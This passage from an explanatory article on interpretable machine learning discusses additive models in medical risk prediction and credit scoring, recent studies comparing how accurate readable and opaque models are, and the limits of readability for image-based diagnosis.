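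A doctor can follow the sum for one patient. The starting value is about −2.2, which corresponds to a 10% risk of death. Being 86 adds about 0.35 and raises the risk to 14%. A fever above 41.5°C adds at least another 1.0, which raises the risk to about 30% or more if nothing else about the patient changes the sum. She can dispute either number, remove it and calculate the risk again.

The readable model's AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for a random forest, which combines many decision trees and is hard to read. These differences are small, but the readable model was no less accurate than the other two.

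The curves also exposed faults in the data. The heart-rate curve had an odd shape, and the researchers found that no patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120. The database had stored every normal rate as zero, the same value it used for missing rates.

In principle, a doctor can easily repair the asthma term by redrawing it. But she has to decide how much risk to add without evidence from the records, which contain no asthma patients who were treated at home. The repaired model would be safer to use, but it would probably score slightly worse on the old records. Caruana warns that deleting asthma from the data would not solve the problem, because other facts, such as wheezing, might then carry part of the same pattern. He prefers to keep such facts in the model, where people can see their effect and edit it.

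A readable term still shows only an association. Caruana and colleagues warn that adding or removing facts and refitting the model could change the other curves. *Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (2025) adds that additive models with similar accuracy can show quite different patterns. As with scorecards, an applicant could therefore get different reasons from two equally good models, but each model's reasons would be the ones it actually used.

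A model's size can also limit inspection. Caruana and colleagues built another model, with more than 4,000 terms, to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. Nobody is likely to study every term, though the researchers found that fewer than 100 usually mattered for any one patient.

### Recent evidence on accuracy

Evidence from 2025 and 2026 mostly supports Rudin where the data are tables of facts. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) reports that additive models remain competitive with neural networks on such data, particularly when there are few cases. Additive models lose accuracy when the outcome depends mainly on combinations of many facts. A term for a pair of facts can represent the salary check, where the lender looks for exactly one of two facts, but it cannot represent a pattern that depends on a combination of five.

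According to the same paper, gradient-boosted trees, which add up the results of many small decision trees, generally do better than deep neural networks on tabular data. A lender that wants only accuracy might therefore choose boosted trees over a neural network. But its model would still be opaque, because nobody can follow hundreds of trees at once.

Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, tested 16 readable methods on 216 datasets. Additive models with curves and methods that search for a formula were best at predicting quantities. For sorting cases into two groups, as in approving or refusing a loan, no method was consistently best, and the features of a dataset did not reliably indicate which one would be, so a lender has to try several. The study compares readable methods only with one another, so it does not show how much accuracy a network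 would have added. However, Billa and colleagues cite a comparison by Kruschel and colleagues as strong evidence against the supposed trade-off between accuracy and readability.

For most credit decisions, and for medical predictions from a table of findings, a network's lack of meaningful steps is a reason to choose another model. A lender that prefers a network should at least have to show that the network is more accurate than the best readable model by enough to matter.

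### Images

Readable models have much less to offer when the inputs are images. The brightness of one pixel means nothing to a radiologist, so a list of points for each pixel would not help. Massachusetts General Hospital runs a neural network on all of its roughly 50,000 screening mammograms a year, according to Undark. Barzilay argues that such models can detect patterns too subtle for the human eye, and asks whether patients should miss out on the benefit because people cannot see those patterns. If Barzilay is right about a particular model, requiring its steps to be meaningful to people would mean giving up diagnoses that no readable model could make. A trial of the model in use would then be the best evidence available.

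Some designs let people inspect part of the reasoning. Moorfields Eye Hospital in London and the AI company DeepMind built a system that reads eye scans and selects urgent cases. It shows the doctor a scan with the parts of the eye labelled, and its possible diagnoses. A doctor who sees that it has labelled healthy tissue as fluid can reject the label and distrust the diagnosis. But the labels also come from a neural network, and she cannot find out why it labelled the tissue as fluid.
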